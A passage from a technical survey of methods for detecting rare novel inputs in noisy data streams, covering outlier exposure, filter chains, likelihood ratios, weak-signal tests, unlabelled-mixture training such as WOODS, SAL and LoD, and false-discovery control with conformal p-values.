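| Energy score trained to be low on leaves and high on noise | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Shah regards the extra class as an upper bound, because people rarely have labelled noise when they first train a model. But outlier exposure used the same 1,600 pictures. The network with the extra class started from general-purpose weights, while the other two started from a finished leaf classifier, so its better result may not be due entirely to the extra class.

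These results are much better than those of Li and colleagues, whose "other" class recognised only things that resembled its training examples. The known data probably explain the difference, since apple leaves look much alike and almost any other picture is easy to tell from them. Li and colleagues do call an extra class the most natural remedy if its examples share some structure and represent what will arrive later. They doubt that these conditions hold in autonomous driving, where each surprise is different.

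Neither study included a new kind of input that the detector was supposed to keep, such as a new leaf disease. A property of classifiers that *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) relies on helps to show what would happen to one. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of known and noise examples, its noise probability q(x) satisfies

$$\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{noise}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)}$$

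Both densities are close to zero for a new leaf disease, so the training data barely constrain their ratio. The result depends on whether the network happens to score the image as more like a leaf or more like the noise.

Another drawback of outlier exposure is that it gives noise the same flat predictions that are supposed to mark a new case, so in a noisy stream, noise rises to the top of the alerts. Training the model with an extra class for noise separates it from new cases.

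The choice of noise examples matters for both methods. One test in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as the known data and 800 others as training outliers. Outlier exposure still had a false-positive rate of 69.2% at a true-positive rate of 95%. The paper's own variant lowered this to 63.6%, but its AUROC was five points lower. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that it is hard to find training outliers that fully represent those met in use.

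### A chain of yes/no decisions

MonuMAI is a phone app that identifies the architectural style of a monument from a photograph. It knows four styles, but users also send it ordinary buildings, monuments in other styles and pictures with no building at all. Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *SeNeDiF-OOD*, screen these inputs with four gates:

1. **Is it a colour photograph of a real scene?** An out-of-distribution detector with ImageNet as its normal data rejects inputs such as handwritten digits and textures.
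2. **Does it show a building?** A classifier trained on 50,000 images of each kind decides.
3. **Is the building a monument?** A second classifier, trained on pictures from Wikimedia Commons, separates monuments from other buildings.
4. **Is the style one of the four?** The app's own classifier, retrained with outlier exposure on monuments from around the world, rejects images for which its predictions are too evenly spread.

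An image that fails one of the first three gates is noise. The paper proposes sending monuments that fail the fourth gate to experts as candidates for a new style.

The test set had 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed monuments in a known style. The app's original filter accepted any image in which it detected an architectural element, and had 41.3% precision and 89.9% recall. The chain raised precision to 88.2% but lowered recall to 76.3%.

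These figures count known styles as the sought cases. For discovery, the share of the 781 unknown-style monuments that reach the fourth gate matters more. The first gate passed 97.8% of the inputs it should pass and the second 98.0%, while the third passed 91.8% of the unknown-style monuments. If the errors are independent and the first two gates pass these monuments at the same rates, 0.978 × 0.980 × 0.918 = 88% reach the fourth gate. The system rejects the other 12% before checking whether their style is new. The same calculation for known styles over all four gates gives 73%, close to the measured 76%, so the estimate is probably about right.

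The fourth gate's results are less clear. The paper reports 81.2% recall on known styles and 92.5% accuracy. With 1,038 known and 781 unknown monuments, that recall would limit accuracy to 89.3%, so the figures must come from a different mix of images or contain an error.

Suppose a chain in the running example keeps 88% of the relevant novel cases, 90% of the known cases and 5% of the noise, and that its errors are unrelated to the novelty score. The detector that flagged 80% of the noise would then raise 36,000 noise alerts a day instead of 720,000. About one alert in 485 would be relevant, compared with one in 7,600 without the chain, but a reviewer would still face more than 40,000 alerts a day.

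An alternative to a chain is one classifier that combines many scores. In 2024, Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, in *COOD*, fed 19 measures, most of them existing novelty scores or parts of them, into a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They set the threshold to flag 1% of the known images that the species classifier had identified correctly. With 972 kinds of Norwegian vertebrates as the known classes, the results were:

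| Foreign images | Random forest | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No organism | 94.6% | 55.3% |
| Norwegian organisms other than vertebrates | 91.3% | 57.7% |
| Vertebrates from outside Norway | 65.7% | 28.7% |

The forest detected foreign vertebrates much more often than softmax did, but it detected images without any organism even more often. A version with several output classes can sort the rejected images into categories, which would help separate these two groups. However, the forest was trained on examples from the same foreign collections, and the test contained only 230 foreign vertebrates.

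### Likelihood ratios against a background model

A generative model's likelihood can depend more on an input's background than on its content. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found this problem in a model of bacterial DNA. Its likelihood depended heavily on the share of a sequence's letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria.

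Their remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part x_B and a content part x_S, which arise independently. They trained one model, p, on the known data and a second, p₀, on copies in which they had replaced letters at random, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys the patterns specific to the known classes but keeps the general statistics. The score is

$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} \approx \log\frac{p(x_S)}{p_0(x_S)}$$

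A low value marks a novel input. The background cancels only if both models fit it equally well.

With clothing images as known data and handwritten digits as foreign data, AUROC rose from 8.9% for plain likelihood to 99.4%. With CIFAR-10 photographs as known data and house numbers as foreign data, it rose from 9.5% to 93.0%. The more realistic DNA test used 10 bacterial classes discovered before 2011 as known data and 60 classes discovered after 2016 as foreign data. AUROC rose only from 62.6% to 75.5% in that test. A classifier that treated the altered sequences as an extra noise class reached 65.2%.

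Critics soon questioned how general the method was. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objected that it adds two settings to tune and requires both models to capture the background equally well. *Resultant* (2024) worked out how much the ratio changes the gap between the average scores of known and foreign data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}[\log p_0(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}[\log p_0(x)]$$

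The change is positive only if the background model assigns a higher likelihood to foreign data than to known data. This is plausible for digits on a plain black background. For static, the background model probably assigns the higher likelihood to known data, so the ratio would narrow the gap.

Altered copies of the known data don't represent the actual noise in a stream. In Ren and colleagues' image test, the ratios of out-of-distribution images clustered around zero. In a noisy stream, irrelevant inputs and relevant new ones would presumably both have ratios near zero, since neither contains the patterns of the known classes.

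A background model trained on real noise might separate them. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several methods as likelihood ratios against a stand-in for foreign data, so the choice of stand-in largely determines what a detector finds. For text, *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a language model fine-tuned on known text with the general model it came from. An operator could reverse this by fine-tuning a copy on the stream's junk messages and looking for messages to which the general model assigns a much higher likelihood than the junk model does. Messages of interest, both known and new, should score high, but so would a new kind of junk. Whether the method would work on a real stream is an open question.

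### A test for a weak signal of known shape

Sometimes the searcher knows what the signal looks like, but it is too faint to see in the noise. Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, model a recording as

$$x = H\theta + w$$

H contains the known signal shapes, such as sine waves with a given period. θ contains their unknown strengths, and w is the noise. The test checks whether θ differs from zero.

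The simplest case has one shape s and independent noise readings with density p. The best test for a very weak signal then uses the slope of the log-likelihood at zero strength:

$$\sum_i s_i\,\psi(x_i), \qquad \psi(x) = -\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}$$

For Gaussian noise, ψ is proportional to the reading. For Cauchy noise, which has frequent extreme spikes, ψ(x) = 2x/(1 + x²), so a reading of 1 counts as 1 but a spike of 100 counts as only about 0.02. Spikes therefore have almost no effect on the test, and no one has to choose a cutoff for them.

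Real noise rarely follows a known formula, and neighbouring readings often depend on each other. Zschetzsche and colleagues therefore train a small neural network on recordings of noise alone to learn the transformation. This avoids estimating the full noise density, which is hard for long recordings. The network maps x to an output y, with mean μ and covariance Σ under pure noise. G is the change in the mean output per unit of signal strength, which the researchers estimate by adding small shifts to the noise. Training then maximises the trace of

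$$J = G^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}G$$

which measures how much information about the signal a linear method can extract from the output. The test statistic is

$$T(x) = (y-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}G\,J^{-1}\,G^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

T is large when the output differs from its average in the way the signal would change it. In long recordings of pure noise, T follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each unknown strength. An operator can therefore choose the false-positive rate without any examples of the signal. With one unknown strength, a rate of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a threshold of about 15.1 for T.

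The researchers tested the method on 10,000 readings from a magnetic sensor, cut into 78 stretches of 128. They added a periodic signal with about 1/355 of the noise's power to these stretches. The method clearly outperformed detectors that used the raw readings, capped large readings, or kept only the sign of each reading. However, 78 stretches are far too few to check a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

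The method assumes that the signal adds to the noise, that the noise has the same statistics throughout and that it is symmetric around zero. Zhou (2026), in *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching...*, drops the requirement that the signal be weak. If p is the density of signal-free images, the full log-likelihood ratio for a signal s is

$$\lambda(x) = -s^{\top}\int_0^1 \nabla \log p(x-\alpha s)\,d\alpha$$

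A denoising network trained only on signal-free images supplies the gradient, and averaging the gradient at five points between x and x − s was enough. The same network works for any additive signal. In a simulated test, the method came close to a much slower reference method for the best possible detector. But training needs the clean version of every noisy image, which is available in simulations but usually not in live streams.

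Both methods suit a search for a specific signal, such as a faint periodic hum from a machine, but they can miss an event whose shape nobody anticipated.

### Assigning each alarm to a cause

In industrial monitoring, an unusual reading can mean that the process changed, the instrument is failing, or something corrupted the value on its way to the software. In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) uses simple detectors to raise alarms for all three, then assigns each alarm a cause.

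The system first calibrates itself on 600 readings. Its detectors then look for outliers, level changes, growing noise and suspicious repetitions. When one of them fires, the system usually waits for 40 readings and then applies a fixed list of rules. Missing values or replayed segments point to the data path, and a stuck or noisier output points to the instrument. A level change points to the process unless it was faster than the process can physically change. For example, if a tank's level can change by at most 0.15 units a second, a jump of 5 units in ten seconds must come from the instrument. The system reports a cause, or "undetermined", with the evidence.

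Some causes look identical from one sensor. A reading is the sum of the true value, the instrument's bias and random noise, so a slow rise in the true value produces the same readings as a slow rise in the bias. In simulated tests, the system attributed only 2 of the 207 instrument drifts it detected to the instrument. With a second sensor that measured how fast the true value was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly.

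Klymenko also injected artificial events into real recordings from a water-circulation rig. With one sensor, the results were considerably worse than on simulated streams:

| | Simulated streams | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Injected events | 2,942 | 2,040 |
| Events detected | 96.3% | 80.8% |
| Detected events assigned the right cause | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| False alarms per hour | 0.22 | 3.6 |

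Two differences explain much of the decline. Some real sensors recorded values in coarse steps, so identical readings were normal and the system had to switch off its checks for stuck and replayed values. The real background also sometimes moved faster than the limit Klymenko had set for the process. As a result, the system misclassified 24 of the 112 level shifts it detected as instrument faults. An operator who ignored instrument alarms would have missed all 24. On the real recordings, the system detected and correctly attributed only 59.3% of process changes of all types.

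The false alarm rate also varied between sensors, from 0.06 an hour on the voltage sensor to about 10 an hour on the two worst. In a separate test, people caused 33 faults on the rig. The system detected 32 of them but raised 46 false alarms an hour. A simple moving-average method detected all 33 with 11 false alarms an hour, but took more than twice as long to react. Klymenko concludes that the system alarms too often for unattended use.

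### What a noise filter throws away

Any noise filter can remove a relevant new case that resembles noise, such as an unknown animal in a blurred photograph. It can also let through a new kind of noise that is unlike anything in its training data.

The second error is much easier to notice. If a new camera fault affected 1% of the inputs in the running example, up to 10,000 extra noise inputs a day would pass the filter, and reviewers would soon see the same fault repeatedly. A wrongly discarded case never appears in the alerts, and the precision of the remaining alerts may look excellent. Real-or-artefact scores in astronomy carry the same risk. Retraining a filter on its own decisions can make the problem worse, because the discarded cases become training examples of noise, as they would in AdaND.

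Where storage is cheap, a team can keep the inputs that its filter rejects and search them again after correcting the filter. This isn't possible in some systems, such as the CMS experiment, whose first filter permanently discards the data from nearly all collisions within microseconds.

### Auditing the discarded inputs

A team can also check a random sample of what the filter discards. The chain imagined above would discard about 865,000 inputs a day: 855,000 noise inputs, 9,990 known cases and 12 relevant novel cases. At ten seconds each, checking 300 of them takes 50 minutes. A sample that size has a 95% chance of including at least one member of any group that makes up 1% of the discards. It would contain three or four known cases on average, so the team would quickly notice if the filter began to reject many more of them.

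The same sample provides almost no protection for very rare cases. If a team checks n of N discarded inputs and finds nothing relevant, it can be 95% confident that the number of lost cases is below about

$$\frac{3N}{n}$$

With 300 checks, the limit is 8,650, although the whole stream contains only 100 relevant novel cases a day. The audit would find one of the 12 lost cases about every 240 days. The team would need to check about 191,000 of a single day's discards, which would take 530 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding one. Estimating recall also takes a lot of checking, for the same reason.

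Uneven sampling makes better use of the time. Suppose 8 of the 12 lost cases are among the 10,000 discards that came closest to passing the filter. If the team takes 150 of its daily checks from this group, it will find a lost case about every eight days. To estimate the total number of lost cases, it divides 1 by each find's chance of selection, so each find in this group counts as 10,000/150, or about 67 lost cases. One find gives a very rough estimate, but the average over many days is correct as long as every discard has some chance of selection. The team therefore has to spread the other 150 checks at random over the rest of the discards. Those checks would find one of the remaining four cases, which look much more like noise, about once every four years.

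## Training a detector on the unlabelled stream

Labelling noise takes work, but a deployed system collects unlabelled inputs without extra effort. Several methods train a detector on labelled examples of the known classes plus an unlabelled mixture taken from the stream. These methods collect the mixture first and then train on all of it, whereas some other detectors update a memory bank while in use. Here, an outlier is any input from outside the known classes, and π is the share of outliers in the mixture.

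### WOODS: rejecting as much of the mixture as possible

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* introduced a method called WOODS in 2022. A detector g labels each input "in" or "out", and a classifier f assigns it to a known class. With m mixture inputs x̃ and n labelled inputs x, training aims to solve

$$\min \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g(\tilde{x}_i)=\text{in}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[g(x_j)=\text{out}] \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \mathbb{1}[f(x_j)\ne y_j] \le \tau$$

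The detector should reject as much of the mixture as it can while rejecting at most a fraction α of the labelled known inputs and keeping the classifier's error at or below τ.

This works because the accepted share of the mixture has two parts:

$$(1-\pi)\,A_{\text{known}} + \pi\,A_{\text{out}}$$

A_known and A_out are the shares of known inputs and outliers that the detector accepts. The first constraint keeps A_known at 1 − α or higher. If α is 5% and π is 10%, the accepted share can't fall below 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and it reaches that level only if the detector rejects every outlier.

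Gradient descent can't train a network on yes/no counts, so WOODS replaces the counts with smooth functions, and the one for the detector is based on the energy score. WOODS handles the constraints with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns them into penalties and increases a penalty's weight when the network keeps violating the corresponding constraint.

The main test used CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and a mixture with 10% outliers. The table shows the share of outliers that each detector missed when its threshold let 95% of known images pass:

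| Outliers in the test | Energy score, no mixture | WOODS, other outliers in the mixture | WOODS, same kind in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.8% | 71.7% | 0.5% |
| Textures | 79.4% | 61.4% | 17.9% |
| Scenery | 80.6% | 64.2% | 37.9% |

WOODS learned to recognise house numbers almost perfectly when the mixture contained them, but still missed most of them when the mixture contained assorted other images instead.

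It also has little to learn from when outliers are very rare. If π were 0.0001, rejecting every outlier would lower the accepted share by 0.01 percentage points. In a mixture of a million inputs, chance alone changes the accepted share of known inputs by about 0.02 points. The paper's error bound reflects this difficulty with a term that grows in proportion to 1/π.

### SAL: filtering first, then training

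Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, split the task in two. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn), first looks for likely outliers and then trains on them:

1. **Compute a reference gradient.** SAL trains a classifier on the labelled known inputs and averages the gradient of its loss over them.
2. **Compare the mixture with it.** For each mixture input, SAL treats the classifier's predicted label as correct, computes the gradient and subtracts the average.
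3. **Find the main direction.** SAL stacks these differences into a matrix and computes its top singular vector v, the direction along which the differences are largest overall.
4. **Filter.** Each input gets the score below, and SAL keeps those above a threshold that lets about 95% of labelled known inputs pass.
5. **Train a detector.** A second classifier learns to tell the labelled known inputs from these candidate outliers.

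$$\tau_i = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\tilde{x}_i, \hat{y}_i) - \bar{\nabla},\; v \big\rangle^2$$

Known inputs should have gradients close to the average. If the mixture has enough outliers with similar gradients, v points towards those gradients and the outliers get high scores.

With CIFAR-100 as the known data, SAL missed 1.9% of outliers on average across five collections. When the researchers replaced the predicted labels in step 2 with random ones, it missed 57.4%. When they used τ as the novelty score, without the second classifier, it missed 33.6%.

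These results all come from mixtures with the default outlier share of 10%, which Du and colleagues chose to represent streams where most inputs remain in-distribution. In an appendix, they varied the share from 5% to 100%, with textures as the outliers. The fourth column below follows from their error rates:

| Outlier share | Outliers the filter missed | Known inputs the filter flagged | Outliers among the candidates | Outliers the final detector missed |
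|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.77% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.73% |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.64% |
| 70% | 23% | 4.7% | 97% | 5.79% |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.88% |
| 100% | 29% | 4.8% | 100% | 5.92% |

(A mixture of pure outliers contains no known inputs, so the 4.8% in the last row must come from other data.)

The final detector was stable even when almost half of its supposed outliers were really known images. The outlier share had more effect on the results for other types of outlier. SAL missed 6.2% of scenery images when the share was 5% and 1.3% when it was 50%.

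The stability probably wouldn't extend to a share of 0.0001. If the filter's error rates stayed the same as at 5%, only about one candidate in 490 would be an outlier. Even that is optimistic, because so few outliers would hardly influence the direction v. To keep one term in the paper's error bound constant as π falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, SAL would need a million times as many labelled examples, because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/π². Such bounds are often pessimistic, but nobody has shown that SAL works at these shares.

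### Later methods and a test on plant diseases

SAL's filter needs a threshold, and its scores come from a classifier that has seen only known inputs. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid both in *LoD*. They label the whole mixture as one extra class, "class K + 1", and train a classifier on it together with the K known classes.

LoD labels every input in the unlabelled mixture as an outlier during training. The loss falls quickly for actual outliers because their label is right. It stays higher for known inputs in the mixture because their label is wrong and contradicts the labelled examples, which outnumber mixture inputs three to one in each batch. LoD averages each mixture input's loss over the whole training run, splits the averages into two clusters and treats the inputs in the low-loss cluster as outliers. It then trains a final detector much as SAL does.

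Geng and colleagues also built harder tests, in which known classes and outliers come from the same image collection. The table shows the average share of outliers missed:

| Outlier share | Standard tests: WOODS / SAL / LoD | Harder tests: WOODS / SAL / LoD |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8% / 1.9% / 1.6% | 37.9% / 19.2% / 13.4% |
| 50% | 6.7% / 1.4% / 1.1% | 28.4% / 19.2% / 12.9% |
| 90% | 3.6% / 1.8% / 0.7% | 25.6% / 19.4% / 12.6% |

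LoD's advantage over SAL varied across the harder tests. At an outlier share of 10%, LoD missed 2.6% of images from the held-out CIFAR-10 classes, while SAL missed 13.0%. On a small version of ImageNet, the two were nearly equal, at 47.6% and 48.4%. Like the adaptive thresholds described earlier, LoD's clustering finds two groups even if the mixture contains no outliers.

One method in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) applies the same approach to text, using unlabelled answers from language models to train a detector of false ones.

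WOODS did less well in Shah's 2026 evaluation on apple leaves. The mixture contained 1,505 leaf photographs and 1,600 unrelated pictures, so about half were outliers. WOODS reached an AUROC of 77.7% on cars, 87.4% on textures and 76.2% on flowers. This was better than softmax confidence but worse than outlier exposure and the trained energy score, both of which were given the same 1,600 pictures without any leaves mixed in.

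Training was also unstable. With the first settings, the penalty for rejecting leaves grew without limit and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah fixed this by cutting the learning rate for the penalties from 0.1 to 0.001, allowing 10% false alerts instead of 5%, and capping the penalty weight. Shah tuned each method only lightly, so WOODS might do better with more tuning. The evaluation didn't include SAL or LoD.

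### When most outliers are noise

These tests give every outlier equal weight. When the noise lies outside the known classes, outliers make up 90% of the running example, a share that SAL and LoD handle well on the benchmarks. But even a perfect filter would pass the final classifier 9,000 pieces of noise for every relevant novel case. If the classifier got all 100 relevant cases wrong, its error rate on the outliers would rise by only 0.011 percentage points, so training would do little to correct those mistakes.

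The filter may lose the relevant cases even earlier. SAL's direction v would follow the gradients of the noise, so a relevant case whose gradient points elsewhere would get a low score. In LoD, a network might fit the common kinds of noise quickly and a rare new kind slowly, so LoD would cluster the rare kind with the known inputs.

This training produces a noise detector without noise labels. A team could use it as a filter, but it would carry the same risk of discarding relevant cases as any other noise filter. Finding the relevant cases requires a comparison in which the noise cancels out.

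### Comparing two mixtures

Particle physicists use a method with this property. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, train a classifier to tell two unlabelled mixtures apart. Both contain the same kinds of signal and background, but in different proportions. If signal makes up a share f₁ of the first mixture and f₂ of the second, their densities are

$$p_1 = f_1\,p_S + (1-f_1)\,p_B, \qquad p_2 = f_2\,p_S + (1-f_2)\,p_B$$

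The best score for separating signal from background is the ratio L = p_S/p_B. The best score for separating the two mixtures is p₁/p₂. Dividing its top and bottom by p_B gives

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{f_1 L + 1 - f_1}{f_2 L + 1 - f_2}$$

The derivative with respect to L is

$$\frac{f_1(f_2L+1-f_2) - f_2(f_1L+1-f_1)}{(f_2L+1-f_2)^2} = \frac{f_1-f_2}{(f_2L+1-f_2)^2}$$

This is positive whenever f₁ is larger than f₂, so the mixture ratio rises with L and both scores rank inputs in the same order. The best possible classifier for separating the mixtures is therefore also the best possible classifier for detecting the signal, and training it requires neither labelled examples nor the values of f₁ and f₂.

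In a search for a new particle, physicists take one mixture of collisions from a narrow range of mass and the other from just outside it, because the particle's decays would cluster around one mass. Ordinary collisions should look much the same in both mixtures, apart from their mass.

On a noisy stream, the background would include both noise and known cases. A team that suspects a new kind of input appeared this month could train a classifier to distinguish this month's inputs from last month's. Noise that is equally common in both months doesn't help distinguish them, so training wouldn't push the classifier to respond to it.

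However, the classifier learns any difference between the mixtures, including irrelevant ones. If a camera lens got dirty this month, it would score smudges as signal. In the physics version, the problem arises when other features depend on mass. Freytsis, Perelstein and San (2023) note in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features* that performance drops drastically when this dependence is strong enough.

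The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In the running example, suppose last month had no relevant novel cases, so f₂ = 0, and this month f₁ = 0.0001. The mixture ratio is then 1 + 0.0001(L − 1). For an input that is 1,000 times as likely under the signal as under the background, the ratio is only 1.10, so the classifier has to learn that such inputs are 10% more common this month than last.

### A signal smaller than the daily fluctuation

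Suppose the team knows from a long earlier period how many inputs arrive on a normal day. If inputs arrive independently, the daily count varies by roughly its square root. In the running example, the number of other inputs, about 999,900, therefore varies by about 1,000 from day to day, so 100 extra inputs are too few to detect from the daily total.

Now suppose a classifier keeps half of the relevant novel cases and one in 10,000 of the other inputs. That leaves 50 relevant cases and about 100 others. The number of others typically fluctuates by about 10, so the 50 relevant cases add five times the usual fluctuation. They also make up a third of the remaining inputs.

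Physicists measure this gain with the significance improvement:

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\sqrt{\text{false-positive rate}}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.0001}} = 50$$

The excess grew from 0.1 to 5 times the fluctuation. Formal tests for rare signals refine this comparison. The calculation overstates the ratio if noise arrives in bursts, because the count then varies by more than its square root.

A team must also count the excess on inputs the classifier wasn't trained on. Freytsis and colleagues explain that flexible models can fit chance clusters in the training data as if they were a signal, and those clusters would then look like an excess.

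### How many signals the training needs

*Back to the Roots* (Finke, Hein and colleagues, 2023) measured the improvement on simulated collisions from the LHC Olympics, a public challenge. The signal was a hypothetical heavy particle that decays into two jets (narrow sprays of particles). The mass window contained 772 signal collisions among about 120,000 ordinary ones. The second mixture consisted of ordinary collisions from exactly the same distribution as the background. A real experiment wouldn't have such a sample.

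With four informative features, the best significance improvement was 15, achieved with boosted decision trees. Training on true labels would have raised it by only about 2. Boosted decision trees add up the outputs of many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

The signal in this test was already 2.2 times the background's fluctuation before any selection. When Finke and colleagues reduced the number of signals, the trees needed about 500, or 1.4 times the fluctuation, to keep the full improvement. The ratio of signal to fluctuation largely determined the result, whatever the size of the background.

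The running example starts at 0.1 and would need about 1,440 relevant novel cases in one day, rather than 100, to reach 1.4. The team could instead combine about 208 days of data, because the signal grows in proportion to time and the fluctuation only with the square root of time. Over that period, the new cases would have to stay the same kind and the noise would have to stay stable.

More informative features shorten the wait. With 56 features describing the jets, the trees needed fewer than half as many signals to reach an improvement of 15, or about 52 days' worth in the running example. With enough signals, the improvement rose to about 40.

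### Uninformative features

Someone looking for an unknown kind of input can't know which features will reveal it, so many of the features they use will be useless. *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015) argues that useless features hurt anomaly detection more than ordinary supervised learning. Each useless feature adds a dimension, and the number of examples needed for a simple density estimate tends to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each one also gives normal inputs another way to look unusual by chance.

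Adding useless features moderately reduces the measured performance of detectors that use no labels. *Anomaly Detection via Mean Shift Density Enhancement* (2026) reports that AUROC fell by up to about 10% in ADBench tests when researchers added half as many useless features as there were original ones.

Noise features can harm classifiers trained on two nearly identical mixtures much more. Finke and colleagues added purely random features to the four informative ones. With five noise features, a neural network's best significance improvement fell below 4. With 50, the boosted trees still did clearly better than random selection.

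Freytsis and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic set-up, where the first mixture contained about 760 signals and the second came from neighbouring masses. The network and the trees performed similarly at first, but with 16 useless features the network became essentially ineffective, while the trees kept an improvement of about 7. Retuning the trees recovered much of their original performance. The comparison somewhat favours the trees, because the researchers tuned them but gave the network a fixed design and trained it on only half of the data.

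A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time, so it can ignore useless features. A standard neural network starts by combining all the features and has to learn which combinations matter. Finke and colleagues tested this explanation by randomly rotating the data, which replaces each feature with a blend of all the others. The trees' best improvement halved. With three noise features added before the rotation, the trees did no better than random selection, while the network still did slightly better.

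The advantage of trees therefore depends on features that are meaningful individually, such as a mass or a temperature. Trees may not help much with the features inside an image network, which are often informative only in combination. The type of tree model matters too. With ten noise features, a random forest and an older boosting method lost much of their performance, while the gradient-boosted trees that Finke and colleagues preferred kept most of theirs.

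A feature's usefulness also depends on the signal. Two of the four original features measure how clearly a jet splits into two parts. When Finke and colleagues switched to a particle whose jets split into three, these features carried almost no information, and the network did no better than random selection. The trees still did modestly better, probably because of the two mass features. With the set of 56 features, both models could find either particle.

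## Choosing alerts with a limit on false discoveries

A novelty score only ranks inputs, so raising alerts also requires a cutoff. Several procedures set the cutoff by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alerts among all alerts. They require a reference set of normal inputs, but no estimate of how rare the relevant cases are. An alert counts as false only if its input came from the same distribution as the reference set.

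### Turning scores into p-values

A conformal p-value measures how an input's score ranks among the scores of n reference inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied its use for detecting outliers. If higher scores mean more novelty, the definition is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where s_1 to s_n are the reference scores. If four of 999 reference inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

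If the new input comes from the same distribution as the reference set, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 0.5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.005 or less. This holds for any score, as long as the reference inputs weren't used to train it. A poor score gives novel inputs ordinary p-values, which lowers recall but doesn't add false alerts.

Raising an alert whenever p is at most 0.05 would still flag 5% of normal inputs, or about 50,000 a day in the running example. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, adjusts the limit to the number of alerts. For m inputs and a permitted false discovery rate α, it has three steps:

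1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Raise alerts on the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

Among m inputs, at most about mt normal ones will have a p-value of t or less. If k inputs in total have p-values that low, the share of false discoveries among them is at most about mt/k. Keeping this bound at or below α requires t to be at most αk/m.

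Suppose there are ten inputs and α is 10%. The limits are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028 and the rest are above 0.2, the procedure raises three alerts. The second p-value is above its limit of 0.02, but the second input still gets an alert because the third p-value is within its limit of 0.03.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) tested the procedure on a standard set of space shuttle readings, with 1,000 reference inputs and a permitted rate of 20%. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alerts were false. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports a simulated search of 200 regions, with a permitted rate of 10%, that picked out the ten containing a signal. Anomalies were far more common in both tests than in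 the running example.

### How many reference inputs the procedure needs

To raise 100 alerts among 1,000,000 inputs at a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs p-values of at most

$$\frac{0.1 \times 100}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00001$$

With n inputs in the reference set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the set must have at least 99,999 inputs. With exactly that many, each of the 100 inputs has to score higher than every reference input.

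A smaller reference set lowers recall and also increases the minimum number of alerts the procedure can raise. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, point out that the procedure must raise either no alerts or at least m/(α(n + 1)) at once. With 9,999 reference inputs, the minimum in the running example is 1,000 alerts, ten times the number of relevant novel cases. To be able to raise just one alert, the procedure would need almost 10 million reference inputs.

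Even with an unlimited reference set, a weak detector can miss most relevant cases. The detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate is an example, if its scores for normal inputs and relevant novel cases follow bell curves of equal width and all other inputs are normal. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% would then raise about seven alerts a day, about six of them relevant. The false discovery rate would stay within the 10% limit, but the detector would miss about 94 of the 100 relevant cases.

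Splitting the day into smaller batches makes it easier to raise a single alert, but it can also make a larger share of alerts false. In a batch of 1,000 inputs, a single alert requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. About 905 of the day's 1,000 batches contain no relevant case, and the procedure has up to a 10% chance of raising a false alert in each of them. That could add about 90 false alerts a day to at most 100 correct ones, so nearly half of all alerts could be false even though the false discovery rate within each batch is limited to 10%.

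*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) uses a stricter version for a moving window of a stream, which replaces α with

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{m\pi}}$$

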